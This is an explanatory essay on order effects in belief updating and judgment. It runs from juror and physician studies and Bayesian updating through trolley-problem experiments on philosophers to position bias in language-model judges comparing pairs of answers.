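A second version of the model, for tasks such as estimating an average, uses the current belief as the reference point instead of 0. In that version, mildly supportive evidence can lower a belief that is already high.

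### Which predictions have held up

Researchers can test three of the model's predictions without knowing exactly how strong the evidence is. First, order should make no difference when all the evidence points the same way. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies this prediction to auditors checking a company's accounts. Second, when the evidence conflicts, the last piece should have the advantage, and third, this advantage should grow with the strength of the two pieces.

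*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) supported the predictions about conflicting evidence. Its experiments found a recency effect when the evidence conflicted, and the effect was larger when participants judged the two pieces of evidence to be further apart. It persisted even after training meant to help participants understand the task.

The model also predicts how far each piece of evidence should move a belief. The higher the anchor, the more the same piece of opposing evidence should lower it, as Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*. This prediction can be checked against a 1998 study of 315 physicians by Bergus and colleagues, described in *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012). The physicians estimated the probability that a patient had an infection, and their average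 initial estimate was 0.67. One group saw the patient's history and physical examination first, which raised the estimate to 0.78, and then laboratory results, which lowered it to 0.51. The other group saw the laboratory results first, which lowered the estimate to 0.44, and then the history and physical examination, which raised it to 0.59.

The laboratory results reduced the estimate by 34% when they came first and 35% when they came second, almost exactly as the model requires. The history and examination fit the model less well, moving the estimate 33% of the way to certainty when they came first but only 27% when they came second. So the model predicts a final estimate of 0.63 for the second group, but the physicians gave 0.59. It predicts the correct direction of the order effect but overstates its size. Heard, Rakow and Foulsham later used a modified version of the task and found no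 order effect. Wojciechowski and colleagues report that Heard and colleagues attributed this partly to differences in presentation, and suggested that asking for an initial estimate may have given Bergus's physicians an anchor.

A harder problem for the model is that a weak case for one side of a dispute can increase people's confidence in the other side, as McKenzie, Lee and Chen found in 2002. In the model, an argument for the defence can lower belief in guilt by a lot or a little, but can't raise it.

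Barnett and colleagues reproduced the effect with a game in which two contestants each showed a judge one of five hidden sticks. One contestant would earn money if the judge decided that the sticks averaged more than five inches, and the other if the judge decided they averaged less. In the first version of the study, some judges expected the "longer" contestant to start with the best evidence available. When this contestant showed them a six-inch stick, they rated the chance that the average was above five inches at only 37.5 out of 100. This was reasonable, because if six inches was the best the contestant could do, the other sticks were probably short.

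McKenzie and colleagues fixed the model by raising the reference point *R* to the minimum strength people expect. If they expect 0.3 and hear an argument of strength 0.1, the difference is −0.2 and the argument hurts its own side. This minimum depends on what people have already heard, so a weak defence might help a defendant when it comes first but hurt when it follows a strong prosecution.

The stick game also produced a recency effect. When the contestants showed equally strong sticks, judges leaned towards the one who went second. In the first version, the "longer" contestant had always gone first, but Barnett and colleagues randomized the order when they repeated the study.

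Other models can explain order effects too. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* reports an experiment in which 291 mock jurors heard strong or weak cases from the prosecution and defence in both orders. A model that uses the probability rules of quantum mechanics, but none of its physics, fit the results best. In this model, considering one piece of evidence changes the point of view from which a person considers the next. The basic version of Hogarth and Einhorn's model also fits data of this kind well, but it does less well with very strong evidence.

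Neither version of Hogarth and Einhorn's formula includes time, so it can't explain why the first side gained in Miller and Campbell's study when the verdict came a week later. The formula also treats each piece of evidence separately. Pennington and Hastie found in 1992 that jurors reach stronger and more confident conclusions when the evidence comes in the order of a story. Moving a witness then changes how well the story holds together, as well as how far the juror's belief can still shift.

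### Why order doesn't matter to a Bayesian

A Bayesian juror who updates on a fixed set of evidence ends at the same belief in any order. The easiest way to see this is with odds, the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the suspect is guilty divided by how probable it is if the suspect is innocent. The juror multiplies:

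final odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio of the first piece × likelihood ratio of the second piece

Suppose a Bayesian starts with a belief of 0.5 and responds to whichever side comes first as the juror in the worked example does. Supporting evidence raises the belief to 0.80, which changes the odds from 1 to 4, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Opposing evidence lowers the belief from 0.5 to 0.35, so its likelihood ratio is 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. Together they give odds of 4 × 0.35/0.65, or about 2.15, which is a belief of about 0.68 in either order.

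The result holds even if the pieces of evidence overlap, as when two witnesses repeat the same rumour. The Bayesian discounts whichever witness comes second, and the product of the two likelihood ratios is still the probability of hearing both witnesses if the suspect is guilty, divided by the probability of hearing both if the suspect is innocent.

The order of presentation can itself be evidence. Wojciechowski and colleagues note that prosecutors sometimes hold material back for strategic reasons. A juror who knows this might reasonably draw conclusions from when a document appears. The two orders then contain different evidence, so a Bayesian could reach different beliefs. When an experimenter picks the order at random, it carries no information about guilt, and a Bayesian who knows it was random will ignore it.

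### Sarnoff's experiment with cards

Trials are poorly suited to testing whether people update like Bayesians, because nobody knows the correct likelihood ratios. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, used decks of cards instead. A computer chose one of two decks with equal probability. In one version of the experiment, 60% of the cards in deck A were blue and 60% of those in deck B were orange. Participants saw four cards drawn with replacement and reported the probability of each deck after every card. After three blue cards and one orange, the Bayesian answer is 0.69 for deck A, regardless of when the orange card was drawn.

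Participants saw the odd (orange) card in second, third or last place. Their average belief in deck A was about 10 percentage points lower when that card came last than when it came earlier, while second and third place differed by 1 point. Of the 47 people in the analysis, 33 showed no order effect. The other 14 lowered their belief by an average of 38 points when the orange card came last, and they often ended up favouring deck B after seeing three blue cards out of four. They returned almost to the Bayesian answer if another blue card followed the orange one. In another version with more informative cards (80% of one colour), 11 of 48 people reacted this way.

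Hogarth and Einhorn's model doesn't predict this pattern. After the third of the four cards, people who had seen two blue cards and one orange reported a belief 9 points lower if the orange card had come third than if it had come earlier. For the model to produce a 9-point gap between seeing the orange card third and seeing it second, each card would need a strength of 0.3. With that strength, the model also predicts a gap of about 6 points between seeing the orange card second and seeing it first, but Sarnoff found a gap of only 0.2 points.

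Sarnoff also tested whether participants' responses to a new card depended only on their current belief. A Bayesian who believes there is a 70% chance of deck A should react to the next card in the same way whether the 70% came from earlier cards or from the experimenter. After the four-card rounds, participants made single updates from probabilities that Sarnoff gave them. Sarnoff matched each step in a participant's earlier rounds to a single update by the same person, from the same probability and with the same colour of card.

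People's latest belief did not fully determine their next one, even among those who showed no order effect. When the last card agreed with the majority, beliefs were 6.9 points higher after four cards than in the matching single updates, and 13.6 points higher with the more informative cards. People who overreacted to a conflicting last card overreacted much less when they saw the same card in a single update.

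People seem to have looked at all the cards together instead of adjusting their last answer. Two blue cards and one orange card should count the same as one blue card, since one blue and the orange cancel out. Yet for the same balance, people were 4 to 10 points more confident when they had seen more cards, even after allowing for their previous belief. The screen displayed all the cards drawn so far, which made it easier to consider them together than it would be for a juror relying on memory. Still, the finding counts against any model, such as Hogarth and Einhorn's, in which a new belief depends only on the old one and the next piece of evidence.

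*The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* favours a simpler explanation of recency, that people give too little weight to their previous belief at each step. If they kept only 90% of its weight each time, for example, the first of eight beads would count for less than half as much as the last. In the experiment, people saw eight coloured beads, with the stronger evidence for one colour either early or late in the sequence, and they ended up more convinced when it came late. Sarnoff doubts that the same explanation applies to the card experiment, because information given at the start kept affecting people's beliefs as the cards accumulated.

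### The average of two order-dependent beliefs

Averaging over the two orders removes the order effect, but the result can still differ from the Bayesian answer. In the worked example, the average is 0.65 and the Bayesian answer is 0.68, even though each piece of evidence has the right effect when it comes first. The error comes from the second step, where the model moves the belief by a share of the remaining distance, while a Bayesian multiplies the odds. The errors in the two orders need not be equal and opposite, so averaging may not cancel them.

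The error can be much larger if the juror also misjudges the evidence. Suppose the correct likelihood ratio for the supporting evidence is 2 instead of 4. The Bayesian answer then falls to 0.52. Because the juror overrates the supporting evidence in both orders, both verdicts (0.56 and 0.74) are too high, and no weighted average of them can equal 0.52.

The physicians' estimates show a similar gap. They averaged 0.55 over the two orders, while a Bayesian would have ended at 0.58 if the two pieces of evidence were independent and each warranted the effect it had when it came first.

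In Sarnoff's experiment with the weaker cards, the average belief over people and orders was 0.687, almost exactly the Bayesian 0.69, but partly by luck. The 14 people who overreacted were close to 0.69 when the orange card came second or third and about 38 points lower when it came last, so they averaged roughly 0.56 over the three orders. For them, a single well-chosen order would have been more accurate than the average. The other 33 people must have averaged about 0.74 to bring the overall average to 0.687, so they were too confident in every order, and averaging over orders could not correct that.

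## Moral dilemmas shown to philosophers in different orders

Moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, so researchers can't measure the error in a judgment, as Sarnoff could by comparing each person's belief with the correct probability. They can still test whether people judge the same case differently depending on which dilemma they read first. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman ran this test on professional philosophers, most of whom already knew the dilemmas.

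The best known of these dilemmas is the trolley problem. In the version called Switch, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and a bystander can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. Many people see nothing wrong with flipping the switch, but most think pushing the hiker is wrong. The traditional explanation is the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a foreseen side effect. The hiker's death is the means of saving the five, while the death on the side track is a side effect.

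### Two experiments

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of scenarios to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. Some pairs were versions of the trolley problem. Others contrasted doing harm with failing to help, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and not offering one's own. A third type described the same conduct with different outcomes, such as drunk driving that kills someone and drunk driving that harms nobody. All three groups showed order effects of similar size. Among philosophers, 73% of those who read a Push-type case before a Switch-type case gave both the same rating, compared with 54% of those who read them in the reverse order.

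The difference arises because judgments of Switch change more easily than judgments of Push. People who have just condemned pushing the hiker tend to condemn flipping the switch as well. People who first approve of flipping the switch still don't approve of pushing, so they rate the two cases differently. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that earlier research shows a similar asymmetry. On this account, order affects only judgments of actions that people normally accept, and only right after they have rejected the action in another case.

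In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects for a second experiment. Everyone read Switch and one other case, in random order. The other case was Push for half of them and Drop for the rest. In Drop, a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path, so nobody has to touch the victim. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

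| Case | Average rating when first | Average rating when second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The rating of each case shifted towards that of the case shown before it. Ratings of Switch shifted most, from the good side of the scale to just past the midpoint. Ratings of Push and Drop also shifted, but less, so the asymmetry is a matter of degree.

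Push and Switch got the same rating from 24% of people when Switch came first and from 45% when it came second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. Each person saw only one order, so we can't identify the individuals whose answers depended on it. But the order was random, so the 21-point gap for Push and Switch gives a rough minimum of a fifth of people who would have rated the two equally in one order and not in the other.

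The same participants chose between two responses to a disaster, in a problem adapted from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In one version, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Program A saves 200 of them for certain, and program B has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options described how many people would die, compared with 32% when they described how many would be saved. The corresponding figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%. Everyone then read a similar problem with the opposite wording, and their answers moved towards those given for the first wording.

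### Expertise, familiarity and reflection

Until the early 2010s, almost all experiments on philosophical intuitions had used people without philosophical training. As Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains, this left room for an "expertise defence", the claim that results from lay people need not apply to trained philosophers. The 2015 experiment tested whether any kind of expertise would reduce the order effect.

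Philosophers as a group were no less affected by order than other academics. The experiment was large enough to almost certainly detect even a small difference between the groups in how far the ratings moved. Philosophers showed slightly smaller order effects in the share of equal ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

Asking people to reflect didn't help either, as the order still mattered about as much. Half the participants had instructions to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to variants of the case or different descriptions of it. They also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others over the trolley cases, with a median of 98 seconds on the first compared with 49. Reflection did change their answers, because only 39% rated the two trolley cases equally, compared with 54% of the others.

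Of the philosophers, 77% said they already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of the double effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion about them, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups showed a smaller order effect. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share of equal ratings rose from 26% when Switch came first to 56% when it came second, while among the other philosophers it rose from 42% to 52%. The shift was larger among the ethicists, but there were only 99 of them and the difference between the groups was not quite significant. These comparisons could also have missed a modest benefit of expertise.

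The philosopher Regina Rini finds the results puzzling. Peter Singer has written for decades about whether it is consistent to save a drowning child but give nothing to the distant poor, so when asked, he can remember his answer instead of working it out. If philosophers know the trolley cases equally well, they should remember their answers too, and the order shouldn't matter. Rini suggests that many philosophers either had never settled on an answer or knew that their reactions varied. This would be harmless as long as they didn't rely on those reactions in their work.

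The question about stable opinions was meant to test this idea, and people who said their opinions were stable were just as affected by the order. Rini replies that professionals may be reluctant to describe their own opinions as unstable, so the question may not have picked out the right people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that the order would sway someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the central papers on the trolley problem. Their evidence concerns the wider profession, which includes most of the people who read such papers and decide whether they are convincing.

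### Endorsing a principle afterwards

At the end of the 2012 experiment, participants judged whether, in general, using one person's death as a means of saving several others is morally better than, worse than or the same as saving them with one person's death as a side effect (Schwitzgebel 2012, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*). Answering "worse" endorses the doctrine of the double effect. Of the philosophers who had read Switch before Push, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first.

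The gap grew when the order of the moral luck cases encouraged the same kind of judgment. When both pairs appeared in the order that encourages people to see a difference, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both appeared in the opposite order. Among those with a PhD and a specialization or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel attributes the gap to some philosophers judging the cases under the influence of the order and then choosing a principle that justified their judgments.

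Jeremy Pierce, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, objected that working from cases to principles is a respectable method in ethics. Particularists, for example, think moral reasoning should start with particular cases. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle found this way could still be true, but that such large swings suggest philosophers weren't applying stable principles to the cases. Even if the method is fine, a principle drawn from two judgments is no more secure than those judgments.

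The effect on principles did not replicate in 2015, when 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second. Unlike the original, the new experiment had no moral luck cases, put the disaster problems between the trolley cases and the question about the principle, and told half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers both took part under conditions close to the original and hadn't heard of the earlier research, which is too few to settle the matter. The order effect on principles is therefore doubtful, though the effect on judgments of the cases is well supported.

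### Whether the effect is an error

Many experimental philosophers conclude from such results that philosophers shouldn't use these judgments as evidence for or against moral theories. They argue that whether it is wrong to flip the switch doesn't depend on what a reader saw a minute earlier, so if people's judgments do depend on it, something other than the morality of the action is influencing those judgments.

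By the 2015 figures, at least 21% of people gave an answer that depended on the order. If there is a fact about whether Push and Switch are morally equivalent, these people must be wrong in one order or the other, so averaged over the two orders, at least 10% of all answers are wrong because of the order. Disagreement implies a higher error rate, since about a third of people rated the cases equally and two thirds did not, and one of these groups is mistaken. But philosophers can suppose that colleagues who disagree with them are wrong, which is not a way to dismiss the answer they would have given themselves if they had seen the cases in the other order.

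Even a modest chance of instability can matter when an argument relies on several judgments. If each judgment has an independent 20% chance of being unstable, there is only a 33% chance that all five judgments in a five-step argument are stable.

In *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, Horne and Livengood (2017) reply that the sceptical argument depends on an ambiguity. Most experiments ask for a judgment after each case, so people who judge a case second have read more than people who judge it first. Horne and Livengood call a difference between such judgments an updating effect, and reserve "ordering effect" for differences that remain once everyone has seen all the material.

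Updating effects are common, but they needn't be errors, because the first case may give a reason to see the second differently. Ezio Di Nucci tested a version of the trolley problem in which bystanders can sacrifice themselves. People who read it first no longer found it permissible to divert the trolley onto someone else. That could be a sensible response, since someone unwilling to die for the five may well start to doubt that it is acceptable to make a stranger do so.

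This objection applies to the ratings in the trolley experiments, because people who rated Switch first hadn't yet read Push, and some might have wanted to change their first rating afterwards. If the effect came from learning, it should be weaker among people who had already learned what they could from the cases. But philosophers who knew the trolley problem were no less affected than those who didn't. Reading Push might still have reminded experts of a consideration they already knew, though the instruction to think about variants should have reminded them of it too.

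The objection doesn't apply to the question about the doctrine of the double effect, because everyone answered it after reading all the cases. But the order effect on that question didn't replicate, so it gives the sceptics little support. Horne and Livengood say that evidence for genuine ordering effects is weak, and they seem to be right about these two experiments.

A better test would let people revise their ratings after reading both cases. Aaron Maltais suggested also telling philosophers about the order effect before they reconsidered. Schwitzgebel thought this might reduce the effect, but might also increase it by making people more eager to be consistent. Even if everyone then settled on a stable answer, that answer could be wrong.

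Horne and Livengood also reject the sceptical argument's principle that people shouldn't rely on order-sensitive judgments. Deliberation, memory, testimony and perception are all sensitive to order, so the principle would rule out almost everything people know. In Fechner's experiments with lifted weights, for example, people tended to call the second weight heavier. That is a reason to be careful when comparing nearly equal weights, but people can still tell which is heavier when the difference is large.

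This reply defeats the absolute form of the rule. Schwitzgebel accepts that some order effects are tolerable and says the question is how large and widespread they are. On that standard, the trolley results count more heavily against some judgments than others. The order moved the average rating of Push by only 0.3 points, and people condemned pushing either way. It moved the average rating of Switch by a full point, from one side of neutral to the other. A philosopher could therefore rely on the judgment about Push while treating the one about Switch with caution. However, anyone who doubts a judgment of weight can use a scale, while nobody has an equally independent check on a moral judgment.

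Some apparent errors may come from how people interpret the question. David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, it could be rational to prefer the certain option in one wording and the gamble in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the wording should then have the same effect whether it comes first or second, but its effect was weaker when it came second.

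Horne and Livengood also doubt that one questionnaire could have a lasting influence on a philosopher's views. Schwitzgebel agrees, but worries that opinions might shift one way on one occasion and another way on the next. In one standard variant, the side track loops back towards the five people. Philosophers met this variant in a discussion that started from the ordinary trolley case, and Michael Otsuka wonders whether they would have judged it differently if they had come to it from a case like Push. Otsuka's students mostly condemned a looping case after seeing a case like Push, but that was a show of hands with no comparison group. In a preliminary look at published papers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong relationship between the order in which authors present the cases and the views they reach.

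### Reversing the inputs without reversing the experiences

The Bayesian juror in the previous section reached the same belief in either order because the evidence was the same in both. Order does appear to matter in a form of Bayesian updating proposed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. His rule is for experiences that make something more or less probable without making it certain, such as seeing a piece of cloth in poor light. Its input is the new probability that the experience produces.

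Suppose someone is 50% confident that the cloth is blue. A first glimpse changes this to 70%, and a second changes it to 40%. If the inputs come in the opposite order, the person ends at 70% instead. Critics saw this as a defect, since the same evidence seems to lead to different conclusions.

Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, answered that reversing the inputs doesn't reverse the experiences behind them. The glimpse that raised the probability from 50% to 70% multiplied the odds by 2.33. A glimpse that raises it from 40% to 70% multiplies the odds by 3.5, so it must be stronger evidence that the cloth is blue. If the person has the original two glimpses in the opposite order, and each multiplies the odds by the same amount as before, the final probability is still 40%.

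Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, objects that this doesn't fully rescue Jeffrey's rule. If the same inputs should give the same result in any order, the rule fails. If the same experiences should, the rule has the wrong kind of input, because an input of 70% depends on what the person believed before the glimpse as well as on the glimpse itself.

Lange's point applies to dilemmas too. An experimenter can reverse the order of two texts, but someone who reads Switch after Push may notice different things in it from someone who reads it first. A difference between their judgments therefore doesn't prove that either of them handled the same considerations inconsistently. Answering one question can also change how people answer the next. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* models each question as a small experiment in which people reflect on their own beliefs, and order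 effects appear even though every update is Bayesian. An order effect alone therefore doesn't show that the philosophers reasoned badly, though they may have done so if the order drew their attention to something irrelevant.

### When a decision depends on the path

Natalie Gold and Christian List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, show exactly when order can change a decision, for a person who reasons in a particular way. The person considers propositions one at a time and has an initial disposition on each, which is the judgment they would make if they considered it alone. They follow two rules:

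- If the propositions they have already accepted imply the new one or its negation, they accept what is implied, even if it goes against their initial disposition.
- Otherwise, they follow their initial disposition.

Gold and List give the example of someone who is disposed to accept *P*, "if *P* then *Q*", and not-*Q*. The three can't all be true, but no two of them conflict. With trolley cases in place of the letters, they could be:

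- Pushing the hiker is wrong (*P*).
- If pushing the hiker is wrong, then flipping the switch is wrong (if *P* then *Q*).
- Flipping the switch is not wrong (not-*Q*).

The person accepts whichever two come first, and these force the answer to the third question.

| Accepted first | Accepted second | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing is wrong | If pushing is wrong, so is flipping | Flipping is wrong |
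| Flipping is not wrong | If pushing is wrong, so is flipping | Pushing is not wrong |
| Flipping is not wrong | Pushing is wrong | The "if" claim is false, so the cases differ |

The first row resembles what many people did when they read Push first. The last row resembles the people who read Switch first and rated the cases differently. In 2012, these people also tended to endorse a principle that explains the difference. Few people seem to have followed the middle row, which moves from approving of the switch to approving of the push.

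Gold and List call a person's dispositions implicitly inconsistent about a proposition if the person is disposed to accept everything in two sets of propositions, each consistent in itself, where one set implies the proposition and the other implies its negation. In the example, the first two claims together imply that flipping the switch is wrong, while the third implies that it is not wrong. Their result, from an earlier model by List, is that the decision on a proposition depends on the path if and only if the person's dispositions are implicitly inconsistent about it.

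If two such sets exist, the person can reach opposite conclusions depending on which set they consider first. Conversely, suppose one path leads the person to accept a proposition and another leads them to accept its negation. Everything accepted on a path follows from propositions the person was already disposed to accept, so those propositions form the two conflicting sets, one for each path.

The same model can explain the effect of wording in the disaster problem. Suppose people are disposed to think both that it isn't worth the risk of saving nobody, which would lead them to choose the certain option, and that it is unacceptable to condemn some people to certain death, which would lead them to gamble. In this model, people act on whichever thought comes to mind first. Describing the outcomes as lives saved may bring the first thought to mind before the second, and describing them as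 deaths may do the opposite.

Inconsistent dispositions make an order effect possible but don't guarantee one. The two presentations must also lead the person to reason differently, and whether they do is a question for psychologists. Someone who gives the same answer in two orders may still have inconsistent dispositions that a third order would expose. People with consistent dispositions may also give the same wrong answer in every order.

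The result also depends on the model's rule that what a person accepts first always takes priority, whereas Hogarth and Einhorn's jurors gave more weight to what came last. Gold and List mention another possible rule, under which people keep their disposition on the new proposition and revise what they accepted earlier. The model also assumes that dispositions stay fixed. If someone learns something from Push that changes their disposition on Switch, the theorem doesn't show that their initial dispositions were inconsistent.

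If a person does fit the model, an order effect proves that they must give up at least one of the three claims about the trolley cases, but it doesn't show which one. A utilitarian could give up the claim that pushing is wrong, and a defender of the doctrine of double effect could deny that the two cases must be judged alike. Someone who thinks both actions are wrong could give up the claim that flipping the switch is acceptable. Each would then give the same answers regardless of order, but the three would still disagree with one another.

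## Swapping two answers before a language-model judge

To grade a pair of answers, a program puts a question and both answers into one prompt, labels the answers A and B, and asks a language model which is better. Some prompts allow a tie. Some ask for an explanation before the verdict, and others ask for only a single letter. The program records which model wrote the winning answer, repeats this for each question, and reports the share of questions on which one model beat the other, such as 60%.

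This kind of testing spread in 2023, after Zheng and colleagues released MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, and found that GPT-4's verdicts on the answers matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. Both their team and Wang and colleagues also showed that a judge's verdicts could depend heavily on the order of the answers. In one case, Vicuna-13B's win rate against ChatGPT rose from 2.5% to 82.5% when the two answers swapped positions.

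Both papers recommended judging every pair in both orders, and this became standard practice. Norman and colleagues report flip rates of 25% to 50% in earlier research and recommend the swap as one of five checks to run before relying on a judge.

### Combining the two verdicts

When the two verdicts conflict, an evaluator can average them, as Wang and colleagues did, record a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did, or use another rule. The choice can change the result considerably. Suppose a judge compares answers from models X and Y to ten questions, in both orders.

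| Number of questions | Winner with X in slot A | Winner with X in slot B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | X |
| 2 | Y | Y |
| 3 | X | Y |
| 1 | Y | X |

The judge picked slot A both times on three questions and slot B both times on one. An evaluator who always put X in slot A would report a 70% win rate for X, compared with 50% if X were always in slot B. When the judge sees both orders, the result depends on the rule for combining its two verdicts on each question.

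| Rule | X's win rate | Y's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two verdicts | 60% | 40% |
| Call a split a tie, worth half a win | 60% | 40% |
| Call a split a tie and leave ties out | 67% | 33% |
| Require a win in both orders | 40% | 20% |
| Draw one order at random for each question | 60% on average, but anywhere from 40% to 80% | The remainder |

Averaging and half-credit ties give the same figure here because the judge only picks a winner. They differ when the judge also scores how much better the winner is. If it rates X much better in one order (+2) and Y slightly better in the other (−1), the average is half a point in X's favour, while recording a tie discards that margin.

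Requiring a win in both orders makes sense for someone who wants few mistakes, such as a developer choosing examples to train a model on. But it is a misleading measure of how good X is, because a judge that splits often will give every model a low win rate. Counting splits as half-credit ties causes a milder distortion. Gondara and colleagues scored fine-tuned models this way and warn that a judge with many unresolved comparisons pulls every win rate towards 50%, so rates from different judges aren't comparable. In the example, X won two thirds of the questions on which the judge was consistent. If the judge had split on seven questions instead of four and X had won two of the other three, X's reported rate would have fallen from 60% to 55%.

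Drawing one order at random for each pair adds noise, but it requires only one judgment per question, so an evaluator can use twice as many questions with the same number of judgments. Norman and colleagues drew the order separately for each of the 2,981 pairs in RewardBench, because the benchmark always lists the better answer first and a judge that always picked slot A would get a perfect score. With the proportions in the example, 200 judgments give a standard error of 3.7 percentage points on 100 questions in both orders, and 3.5 points on 200 questions in a random order. For evenly matched models and a fixed number of judgments, using both orders is more precise only if the judge's verdict changes with the order on more than half of the questions. But an evaluator who sees each pair in only one order can't tell which verdicts would have changed.

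Whether a split should count as a tie also depends on whether the benchmark contains real ties. Soumik tested the rule with five judges. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, 24% of the human labels were ties, and counting splits as ties raised agreement with the labels for every judge, by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. Four of the judges had called ties on only 3–4% of the pairs when they saw one order, so adding ties could raise agreement. In LLMBar, one answer is clearly better and the other only looks appealing, so a tie is always wrong. The rule lowered agreement on that benchmark for every judge, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Picking one of the two conflicting verdicts at random would have avoided most of that loss, because its expected accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy in the two orders.

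### Three measures of consistency

You can't tell from a flip rate alone whether the judge favours one position or is erratic. In *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) used three measures to distinguish the two in 15 judges.

Repetition stability measures how often a judge gives the same verdict when the prompt doesn't change. The paper ran each prompt three times, took the share of trials that gave the most common verdict, and averaged that share over all prompts to get the judge's score. A judge that chose at random between two answers would score 0.75, because its three verdicts would all agree a quarter of the time and otherwise split two to one. The best judges scored above 0.95.

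Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. In the ten-question example it is 0.6.

Preference fairness measures which slot gains from the inconsistent verdicts. It runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first slot to +1 for one that always picks the second. Let *p* be the number of pairs on which the judge picked the first slot twice, *r* the number on which it picked the second slot twice, and *n* the total number of pairs. Shi and colleagues multiply each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs and take the difference:

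*r* × *r*/(*r* + *p*) − *p* × *p*/(*r* + *p*)

This looks complicated, but it simplifies to *r* − *p*. Rescaling it to run from −1 to +1 then gives

preference fairness = (*r* − *p*)/*n*

In the example, *p* is 3 and *r* is 1, so preference fairness is −0.2. Norman and colleagues' measure, the gap between slot A's share of wins and one half, would be 0.1. When ties aren't allowed, this gap is always half the absolute value of preference fairness.

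Some of Shi and colleagues' results show why the measures are needed together. DevBench is a set of software-development tasks.

| Judge | Benchmark | Repetition stability | Position consistency | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | MT-Bench | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | MT-Bench | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MT-Bench | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DevBench | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
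| Claude 3 Haiku | DevBench | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its choice on 30% of the MT-Bench pairs when the answers were swapped, but its inconsistent choices favoured the two positions almost equally. Using only one order would therefore hardly change its win rates, though it would change many individual verdicts. Claude 3 Haiku was inconsistent on 77% of the DevBench pairs, nearly always favouring the second position. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured neither position on MT-Bench but leaned towards the second on DevBench, so a measurement of position bias on one benchmark doesn't carry over to another.

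Shi and colleagues also found that prompt length had little to do with position bias, while a large gap in quality between the answers made judges much more consistent. Their measure of quality partly guarantees the second result. They took the judges' own win rates, counting splits as ties, and used the distance from 50% as the quality gap. A judge that split on every pair would produce a win rate of exactly 50%, which implies no gap, however different the answers were. Studies that fix the closeness of the answers in advance provide better evidence.

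### How often judges change their verdicts

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had thirteen judges compare answers to 650 questions, with six answers to each. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy set and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard set. The judges compared every pair in both orders and could call a tie. The table gives the share of pairs on which the verdict changed when the order was swapped.

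| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but in the detailed results the rate for GPT-5 Chat is 43.6%.

Some of this inconsistency has causes other than position bias. The judges ran with some randomness in their output, so a few verdicts would have changed even in the same order, and a change from a win to a tie counts as inconsistent. The human figures need even more caution because they also include ordinary disagreement between people. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different people so that nobody could rely on memory.

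In the same experiment, swapping the order exposed most of the incoherence in Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on the hard set. Six answers make 15 pairs, which gives 30 verdicts per question. Feng and colleagues counted how many of the 30 would have to change before all of them fitted a single ranking, and the average was 4.1. The two orders gave conflicting verdicts on 25% of pairs, or 3.75 per question, and each of those pairs needs at least one change. The remaining changes repair circles, in which a judge prefers the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The number of remaining changes probably understates the number of circles, because a pair with conflicting verdicts can often fit into a ranking either way.

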